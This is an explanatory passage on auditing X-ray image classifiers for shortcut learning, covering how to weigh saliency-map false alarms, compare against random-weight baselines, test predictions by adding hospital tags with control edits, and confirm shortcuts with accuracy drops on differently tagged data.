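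False alarms are tolerable when explanations are used to suggest hypotheses, as long as someone checks each one. Suppose that 10% of models use a hospital tag, and that the map highlights the tag for 80% of those models and for 50% of the others. Only 15% of the models with a highlighted tag would use it. The highlighted tag would still be a better place to start than a random patch of the X-ray, but a poor reason to reject a model.

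The first check is to compare the map with one from a network that can't have learned the shortcut, such as a network with random weights or one trained on data without the tag.

The auditor then has to name a property of the region that might matter and predict what changing it will do. For the hand X-rays, the auditor would predict that adding the hospital's tag to an adult's X-ray makes the network classify the patient as a child. The spurious score measures this effect over many pictures. Other edits of the same size serve as a control, as in the COVID-19 study that swapped random patches as well as markers. If adding the tag changes the network's answer far more often than the control edits do, the network relies on the tag.

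To establish that the rule is a shortcut, researchers must show that the model relies on it and that accuracy drops on data in which the tag and the diagnosis no longer go together, such as X-rays from a hospital that tags its patients differently. Someone who understands the task must also confirm that the tag shouldn't count toward the diagnosis.
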